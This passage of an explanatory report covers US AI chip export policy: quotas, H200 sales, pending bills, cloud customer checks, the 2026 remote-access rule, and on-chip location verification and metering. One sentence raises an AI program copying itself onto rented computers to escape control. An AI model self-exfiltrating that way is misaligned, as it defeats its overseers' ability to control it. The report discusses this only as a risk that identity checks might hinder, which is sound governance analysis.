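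The standard quota for a middle-tier country was about 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards it. Large cloud companies could apply for a status that let them build beyond the quotas, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. BIS also proposed to control the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's executive order used for reporting.

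The Diffusion Rule went well beyond the original case for export controls, which rested on the claim that China is a military rival. Quotas for Poland, Switzerland and India needed a further argument, either that chips would reach China through those countries or that the most powerful AI should stay in the United States and closely allied countries, whoever the customer was. Companies and foreign governments protested. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

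The replacement was slow to arrive, and the Diffusion Rule stayed in the federal code for another 18 months. In February 2026, Morgan Lewis warned data-centre companies that nothing would prevent this or a later administration from enforcing it. The firm also noted that officials were applying many of the rule's ideas one deal at a time. For instance, when the administration authorised chip sales to Middle Eastern countries in the middle tier, it attached security and reporting requirements like those the rule would have imposed.

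BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the country tiers and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so the administration dropped the quotas but retained the legal authority behind them. The same rule introduced the restriction on remote access.

### Selling the H200 to China

Policy towards China itself changed several times in the meantime. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

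BIS put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. Sellers still need a licence, but officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, fails both, with 36,000 and 8,000. The memory test addressed the weakness that the H20 had exposed, although this time BIS used it to decide which chips China could have.

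Licences come with conditions. The seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. For each product, its shipments to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and sales for military use remain illegal.

The administration shares the hawks' goal but disagrees about the method. It argues that the United States stays ahead when other countries build on American technology, so sales abroad serve national security as well as business. On this view, when a Chinese company buys H200s, Huawei does not get to supply it. Critics reply that China cannot make enough good chips, so every H200 adds to its supply and Huawei can still sell everything it makes. Who is right depends largely on how quickly Chinese production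 would grow with and without American competition.

Few H200s have reached Chinese buyers under the new policy. Nvidia has said the licences granted in May 2026 attracted little interest, and Roll Call put H200 sales in China at less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, nevertheless accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that it had put in place the most rigorous controls in modern history. The rules partly support both claims, since the administration let China buy a stronger chip than Biden did and later placed new restrictions on third countries.

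### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The executive branch made all these changes on its own and can reverse them the same way. Members of Congress who distrust that arrangement have tried to write the controls into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that authorises Pentagon programmes. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, so supporters of smaller measures often attach them to it.

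In 2025 the Senate approved Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to serve American customers before selling to China, but the final defence bill for 2026 left it out. The White House had reportedly opposed it after protests from Nvidia (The Star, *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms*, 2025). Banks's office argues that the idea survived in the January rule's protections for American buyers.

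Senator Jim Banks's new bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would bar exports of the most advanced chips, including the Blackwell generation, to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months. An earlier version set the period at two years, according to a news report reposted in his office's *Tech* (2026). If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028, some seven months before the end of his term.

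Chips below that level, such as the H200, would remain available under stricter conditions. The Commerce Department would have to license exports individually, with no blanket approvals. Before approving any, it would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not:

- reduce the supply of chips for American customers, or take up factory capacity that could serve them
- break the existing rules on who may use the chips and for what
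- help unauthorised users gain remote access

Banks presents this as a way to reinforce Trump's policy, and the 18-month bar matches the current refusal to sell Blackwell chips. But a law would stop Trump from changing that policy in a trade negotiation, as he did with the H20 and the H200. Some members wanted to go further, and Morgan Lewis mentions bipartisan proposals to let Congress veto certain chip sales. Certification instead leaves the decision with the Commerce Department and makes it answer to Congress for the consequences.

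### The MATCH Act

Denying China chips works only while China cannot make enough of its own. The MATCH Act is meant to prolong that period by restricting China's access to chipmaking machines. The United States has controlled exports of its chipmaking equipment since October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions in 2023, but their rules still differ from the American ones, so a Chinese factory that cannot buy an American tool may be able to get a similar one from a Japanese company or from ASML in the Netherlands.

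Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate with Schumer and two others. It would instruct the Commerce and State departments to persuade allied countries to adopt matching controls. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own licence requirements to that country's equipment makers. The bill also covers maintenance, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). That could affect China sooner than a ban on new sales, because Chinese factories already own many of these machines, which need regular servicing and spare parts.

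The Dutch government has objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML. China already cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so the dispute concerns the older deep ultraviolet ones, which Chinese factories use for their most advanced chips. American industry groups have also lobbied against the act, and the Chinese government says such measures would disrupt the global chip industry.

The hawks need the allies' cooperation because no one country makes all the tools, yet the bill relies on threatening those same allies. Its supporters can reply that if a Japanese or Dutch competitor makes the sale instead, an American firm loses business and the rival state still gets the tools. The threat will work only as long as allied manufacturers depend on American parts and technology, and it gives them a reason to find alternatives.

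### The 2027 defence bill

The House passed its version of the 2027 defence bill on 22 July 2026, as Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports. That month, Senate leaders put the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips after sale, into a package of amendments to the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three. But Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, and it stalled until after the November elections.

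Support grew after a scandal that month over Nvidia's dealings with a company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that a consensus for limiting chip exports to China was developing in Congress, according to Reuters. On 3 December Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

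Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the three bills needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. The agreed package keeps the ban on Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months. The final text had not come out as of 4 December, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Until it appears, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the certification requirements or the threat to allied equipment makers remain unchanged.

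Trump's position is unclear. The administration had taken no public view of the bills by July, and in September its spokesman defended the existing controls without endorsing new ones. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, believes Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending and money for the war, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). Trump did veto a defence bill in December 2020, over provisions unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him within days.

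## Checking who rents computing power

For most of the period since 2022, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could legally rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Researchers and the Biden administration wanted cloud companies to identify their customers and report those training very large models. In November 2026 the Trump administration instead introduced a licence requirement that depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered.

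### Why renting is easier to control than selling

A government loses most of its control over a chip once the chip has been exported. It cannot recall the chip or see what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine many small orders into one large cluster. A cloud company only rents out its chips, so it knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut any of them off immediately. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) concluded that checks on cloud customers would be more precise than a ban on selling chips, and easier to adjust as risks changed.

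Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds, which a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. They expected a ban to lose American companies business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. Customers who stayed with American clouds would keep relying on American software, and their suppliers would remain subject to American law. Egan and Heim would have denied large amounts of compute only to firms on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. The government could add restrictions later if the records revealed a danger.

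A provider can stop a training run by cutting off the customer, but a customer who has finished training can download the model's weights and use them on other machines. Checks therefore have to happen before or during training to have much effect.

Egan and Heim also wanted to make AI safer in the United States. In 2023 American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, so officials could not use their records to find every company developing frontier AI. The proposed scheme would cover American customers as well as foreign ones. It might also hinder an AI program that tried to copy itself onto rented computers, because every customer would have to be a real legal entity.

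### A scheme borrowed from banking

Egan and Heim suggested starting with customers who used as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They cited an estimate that training it had cost $50 million. The cloud company would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors. It would also identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it. It would then check this information against government registries.

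The provider would then ask the customer what the compute was for and watch for use that did not match the answer. It would report to the government any customer who fit a high-risk profile. Warning signs might include unexplained funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than current frontier models need.

A customer's total use builds up over time, so the provider may not know at the start who will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and ending access at the threshold if the identity checks were incomplete. They expected few borderline cases because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much. However, with experiments included, a company's total use can be two to four times the compute of its final training run. A threshold based on total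 use will therefore catch some customers whose finished models fall below it.

Banks' experience shows how such a scheme can fail. The Bank Secrecy Act required American banks to report certain transactions, but from 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the duty and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 sharply increased reporting, but it also made customers more evasive. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide its work among several cloud companies. Providers would have to compare records to notice, and American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

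US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expected cloud checks to cost far less, because they would involve only a few large providers and a small number of their customers. That is plausible for a threshold at the level of GPT-4 in 2023. But they also expected more developers to cross it as training runs grew, so the government would have to revise the threshold repeatedly to keep the scheme small.

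### Four roles for cloud companies

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave providers a larger part in regulation. They compared cloud companies to airlines, which already check passengers' identities and refuse boarding on a government's behalf, and described four roles:

- **Securer:** the provider protects the data centre and its network, which helps to keep model weights from thieves.
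- **Record keeper:** it keeps information about who used how much compute and when, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer.
- **Verifier:** it checks customers' identities and compares what they say about their work with what the hardware shows.
- **Enforcer:** it limits or ends service to customers who break the rules.

Cloud companies already keep records and close accounts for business reasons. Their security is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues thought it almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Providers also can't block one model while leaving the customer's other work running, unless they look at the customer's code or data.

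The verifier role would add most to the reporting duties that governments have placed on AI developers. If a developer said it had used a large cluster to train several small models, none of which it had to report, the provider could check whether the pattern of use supported this. The provider could also withhold a cluster until the developer proved it had notified the government of a planned training run. Under Biden's 2023 executive order, American developers reported their own training runs, and the order did not say how the government would check the reports.

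Many frontier developers, however, do not rent from an independent company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other developers have close partnerships with their cloud providers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of compute, so that no company could avoid them by claiming to have no customers. This would close the legal gap, but a company is a less reliable check on itself than an outsider would be, and a provider has commercial reasons not to report its most important partner.

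### What a provider can learn without reading the data

Billing records show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. The provider can use these records to estimate the most compute that a training run could have used. A customer with 10,000 H100s for 30 days, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform about 10^25 operations. The provider can then rule out a run of 10^26 operations on its own machines without knowing what the customer was doing.

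When the total is large enough, the provider still has to find out whether the customer trained one big model, trained many small ones or answered users' questions. Electricity use and network traffic help distinguish these uses. In 2024, training a frontier model kept tens of thousands of chips busy fairly constantly, and the chips exchanged data with each other in regular patterns but sent little to the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collected such measurements to improve their services.

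Software can sort workloads on this basis. Using records of more than 3,000 workloads from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers built classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The result may not apply to commercial clouds, because the researchers in such studies ran most of the workloads themselves, probably with more uniform software than real customers use, and on few types and sizes of cluster. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer could also disguise its training run, though this would probably slow the run down. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare their plans and following up when the measurements are unclear.

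Splitting a training run among providers is harder to detect. A developer could train a model for a month with one company, save the weights and continue with another, without reaching the limit on total computation at either. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the computing speed available to each customer as well as the total computation used. A cluster fast enough to complete a reportable run within a few months would then attract attention before the customer had done much computation on it.

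None of these measurements can show which data a developer used or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. Confidential computing might eventually provide some of that evidence. It uses a protected area inside the chip that keeps the customer's code and data secret but can certify specific facts about them. The H100 has this feature, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested it for such checks in commercial use.

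### The executive order and the proposed identity rule

Biden's executive order included duties for cloud companies, separate from those for AI developers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry them out, drawing also on an order against cyberattacks that President Trump had signed three years earlier. The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes that verified the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, however little compute the customer rented.

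A provider would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a very large model. Under the order's initial definition, the run had to use more than 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Some runs could have met the first condition but not the second, so providers would not have had to report them. Heim and colleagues give about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days as an example of what 10^26 operations requires. A cluster of that size peaks at about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the second threshold.

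The rule would have let the government order a provider to restrict an account, or all accounts from a country, but only in response to a pattern of malicious cyber activity by foreign users. It gave no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later prove dangerous, and it did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to add identity checks for American developers of frontier models. They took no position on the wider duty to identify all foreign customers. Critics, including a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, had called that duty ineffective against cyber threats and raised concerns about privacy and the competitiveness of American providers.

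Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on training runs. The revocation left Trump's own earlier order in place, so the identity checks could in principle return. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology still said cloud services lacked a dedicated system of controls, although BIS had begun to require identity checks for chips licensed for sale to China.

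### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement to the export regulations at 15 C.F.R. 744.24, effective 19 November 2026. The requirement applies to the chips in a data centre, not to the rental service, so BIS can restrict remote access without entirely abandoning its view that a cloud service is not an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China.

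Officials will judge each application on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule a logical extension of its controls on Chinese companies' purchases outside China. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the agency had reaffirmed those controls in June. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to align controls on remote access with those on shipped chips.

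The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for an online shop or posts for a social network. A Chinese retailer can rent thousands of chips for that purpose without triggering the requirement, but not to train a chatbot. The data centre therefore needs some idea of what its customer is doing, as well as the customer's nationality, which brings back the difficult problem of classifying workloads.

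BIS adds together the compute in data centres that share resources and balance work as a single system. An operator with 400 H100s for Chinese customers at each of two linked sites would provide about 12.7 million TPP and exceed the threshold, though neither site would alone. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest.

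If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original export. BIS also removed an exemption that often applies to foreign products with only a small share of American parts, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule.

Data centres that already provided this much compute to the listed companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster consider BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge, which matters to operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed contracts with Chinese companies.

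The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil doesn't depend on what the seller knows about the final user, so it can catch a shipment whose real customer is hidden behind a local company. The exemption for American firms requires monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

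Industry had no formal chance to object before the rule took effect. Johnson reports that Commerce used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice-and-comment period, although companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted by Stan had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

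### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since those chips never leave the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by February 2026, would help close this gap. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act to extend BIS's authority to cloud computing services. BIS could then control access to the chips directly, even if there were no export or transfer abroad.

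The Institute for Security and Technology asked a working group how such limits might work. Its members thought it "quite doable" to restrict the use of overseas data centres, because the government can attach conditions to chip exports. They found foreign use of American data centres legally more complicated, and the bill would give BIS a clearer basis for restricting it. BIS would still have to decide which customers needed a licence and for how much compute, so members of Congress could support the bill without agreeing on a threshold. The bill is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to include in the 2027 defence bill.

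### Comparing the two thresholds

The 2024 proposal counted the total operations in a training run, while the 2026 rule measures the peak performance available to customers at any one time. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the two can be compared:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s
- 760 H100s at 40% of peak ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

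Chinese customers could thus reach the 2026 limit with a cluster that would take over ten years to complete a run reportable under the 2024 proposal. Renting that cluster at $1.80 per chip-hour would cost about $12 million a year. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

The low limit makes more sense if the concern is use as well as training. BIS mentions both, and lists weapons development and cyber-espionage among the dangers. A cluster of 760 chips could run many copies of a large model. But the rule does not cover a British or American company that trains a model with ten times the compute specified in the 2024 proposal, and the proposal would not have required a training report on a Chinese military contractor using 700 H100s.

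| Measure | Customers it covers | Trigger | Consequence | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Any large customer, American or foreign | Compute on the scale of GPT-4's training | Identity checks; reports on high-risk customers; denial for the Entity List | Proposed 2023 |
| Commerce identity rule | All foreign customers of American cloud companies | Opening an account; a separate report for runs above 10^26 operations | Identity checks and reports to Commerce | Proposed January 2024; unfinished when Biden's order was revoked |
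| BIS remote-access rule | Companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other embargoed countries | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Chips in the data centre need a licence | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips | Left to BIS | BIS could require licences for access | Passed by the House |

Someone can support identity checks for cloud customers without supporting the November rule. Egan and Heim wanted officials to learn more about most Chinese customers before restricting them, but BIS now requires a licence for a large Chinese customer even if nothing in its record suggests a danger. People who mainly want to keep China's total compute low may see that as an advantage, because the rule does not depend on identifying dangerous customers one by one.

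Whether the rule reduces that total depends on how customers respond. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that they may move to providers outside American control, or buy chips and smuggle them if renting becomes too difficult. They could also split their work among many small rentals. Some members of the institute's working group noted that if a customer can divide a job among ten clusters, the government may need a threshold ten times lower to catch it. That would subject many more ordinary researchers and startups to checks.

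## Location checks and licences built into chips

Export controls and cloud rules rely on companies' records, and smugglers falsify theirs. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route: a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

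Some proposals would therefore get the evidence from the chip itself, or make the chip enforce the rules. They go by names such as "on-chip governance" and "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which cover four separate functions: checking a chip's location, metering its use, making it renew a licence and disabling it remotely. A government that can check a chip's location can't necessarily do the other three, and the arguments for each differ.

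### Four functions

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is without affecting how it runs. Supporters want it mainly to generate leads for BIS, which has few investigators. A list of chips that no longer check in from the data centre that bought them would show investigators where to look first. Some supporters also expect location verification to help exports. The findings at the start of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggest that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

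Usage metering counts the operations that a chip performs. Its supporters want to use it to check what developers report. Applying thresholds such as 10^26 operations depends on developers' own figures, and Ansari finds that none of the United States, the European Union and Britain has set up an independent technical way to verify those figures.

A renewable licence can run for a set period or a set number of operations. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presented such mechanisms as a more precise alternative to banning sales. In another 2024 report, researchers at the research organisation RAND made a similar case and looked for mechanisms strong enough that the government could exempt chips containing them from export controls.

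Remote disabling, often called a kill switch, lets someone turn off a chip by sending it a command. Its most obvious use is against chips the authorities know are stolen, but a thief can keep a chip offline so that the command never arrives. A licence handles this case better, because an offline chip stops working when its authorisation runs out. The same feature makes licensing riskier for honest owners, whose chips will also stop working if the issuer goes out of business, suffers a cyberattack or refuses to renew.

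| Function | What it does | If the chip stays offline |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Limits how far the chip can be from a trusted server | The server gets no reply; the chip keeps working |
| Usage metering | Counts operations | The chip keeps counting, but nobody sees the total |
| Renewable licence | Stops or slows the chip when authorisation runs out | The chip stops or slows down |
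| Remote disabling | Stops the chip on command | The command never arrives; the chip keeps working |

### How ping-based verification works

Ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification, relies on the time a signal takes to travel to a chip and back. It needs a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, and a chip that can prove its identity. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary encryption key already inside its processors. A typical check has four steps:

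1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied.
4. The server halves the time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. Part of the route could be a radio link, so a cautious regulator might instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

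A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, because the owner can't remove the signal's travel time. But a reply may also be slow because the signal took an indirect route, the network was busy, or the owner told the chip to wait, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be 4,000 km from the server or in the same building. A regulator therefore can't use pings to show that a chip is in China. It can only ask the owner to show that the chip is close to where it should be, and investigate if the owner fails.

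Suppose a smuggler has moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A server in Singapore would have to wait at least 26 milliseconds for the chip's reply over fibre, whereas a chip still in the city could answer in one or two. Another computer left in Singapore couldn't answer in the chip's place, because it wouldn't have the secret key. It would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which would take just as long. To defeat the check, the smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip or find a flaw in the software that uses it.

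Satellite positioning is more precise than delay-based checks but less suitable, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler can easily fake them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that delay-based checks are much harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls, which mostly require knowing which country a chip is in.

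Location checks must be more precise in some countries than in others. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. That takes a landmark close to the data centre and a fast connection between them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method can, at best, place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km). By the same arithmetic, this would require a reply in about a third of a millisecond. Even a tenth of a millisecond spent computing the signature would make the chip seem 10 km further away.

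IAPS concluded that developers could build such checks purely in software, and fairly cheaply. Transformer cites an estimate by IAPS researchers that updating Nvidia's firmware (the software that controls the chip's basic functions) might cost less than $1 million. IAPS expected the scheme to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out, so the real cost could be lower.

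None of this reveals who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore. An American firm might be using it to serve cloud customers, or a middleman linked to China might have put it to work training models. A location check gives the same result in both cases. The November 2026 rule on remote access deals with the second case, but only if somebody knows who the customers are.

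### CSET's comparison of five methods

The most detailed evaluation of location verification comes from Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at CSET. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Feldgoise about their report, *Tracking AI Chips*. They compared five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
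- inventory management tools
- geolocation, by GPS, by pings or by the networks that a chip connects to

The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. None of the other methods was secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

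To compare the two that did, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers needed so many scenarios because nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, but these give only a minimum, and estimating the total requires guessing what share of smuggling goes undetected. A ranking that holds in every scenario is useful despite this uncertainty, though it still depends on the model's assumptions about what the two methods cost and how well they work.

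The result shows which of the two methods is more cost-effective, but not how much smuggling either would stop. Feldgoise says that ping-based verification has serious limitations. It should deter some smugglers by forcing them to spend money on getting around the checks, but he considers the size of this effect unknowable. CSET doesn't expect any form of enforcement to prevent smuggling completely. The realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings.

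A ping-based scheme would still need physical inspections, because a chip that stops replying may have been smuggled to China, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a misconfigured firewall. CSET therefore recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on leads.

### Counting operations inside the chip

Location checks can use features that chips already have. A trustworthy meter is harder to build, because the chip's owner keeps the meter for years and may have good reason to tamper with it. Ansari describes three designs.

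Petrie's first proposal would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls circuitry that the chip can't work without, and holds a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. To top up the allowance, the block generates a random number, and the licence issuer has to sign a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. The random number changes each time, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

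Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks to unlock the whole chip, but each block is physically exposed because no single protective casing surrounds them all.

A later design by Petrie and colleagues, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts the controls in one place. A separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors every instruction and data transfer to and from it. Supporters argue that one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, and that monitoring all the traffic lets the processor count operations without counting any twice. They recommend open-source designs for the processor's most sensitive parts. But an attacker who compromises the processor defeats the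 entire system, and nobody has published a study of how much monitoring all the traffic would slow the chip.

RAND pointed out that a cheaper design could use the counters the H100 already has for operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power consumption. Engineers could add logic that stops the chip when a counter reaches a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined opponent. Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware. The counters might be adequate for domestic regulation of companies that mostly want to comply.

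A meter that counts a chip's operations could be used to limit training. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.42 × 10^19 operations a day, so a licence for 10^21 operations would last about 29 days. A developer would need 100,000 such licences for a training run of 10^26 operations, and the issuer could prevent the run by refusing to grant that many. However, a company that used the same number of operations to answer users' questions would need just as many licences. A simple counter can't distinguish training from inference, so the issuer would also have to know what the chips were being used for or accept that the limit applies to both.

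### What is ready and what would take years

These mechanisms differ in how close they are to use, though supporters and critics often discuss them as if they did not. Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Where the literature disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

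The mature mechanisms mostly operate outside the chip. They include cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, and software that classifies workloads, provided that the customer isn't trying to fool the software. Electricity monitoring is crude, because a power meter can reveal a large cluster but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study measures how often it would raise a false alarm. Ansari places on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement by the hardware itself among the least mature mechanisms, and an international treaty would need these most.

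Ansari relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of how long the full set of on-chip mechanisms would take. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had them. If the companies began in December 2026, the mechanisms would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A software update can't add a guarantee processor to chips that customers already own, so those chips would remain unmetered until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

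How secure the mechanisms must be depends on whom they are meant to stop. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. No chip is likely to withstand a state with unlimited time to take it apart, so Ansari suggests that hardware need only reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. This works only where an inspector can examine the chip, so smuggled chips would still have to resist tampering.

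### The Chip Security Act, 2025 to 2026

Congress has focused on verifying where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House with members of both parties. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. It defined a "chip security mechanism" as a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism, and didn't list acceptable methods.

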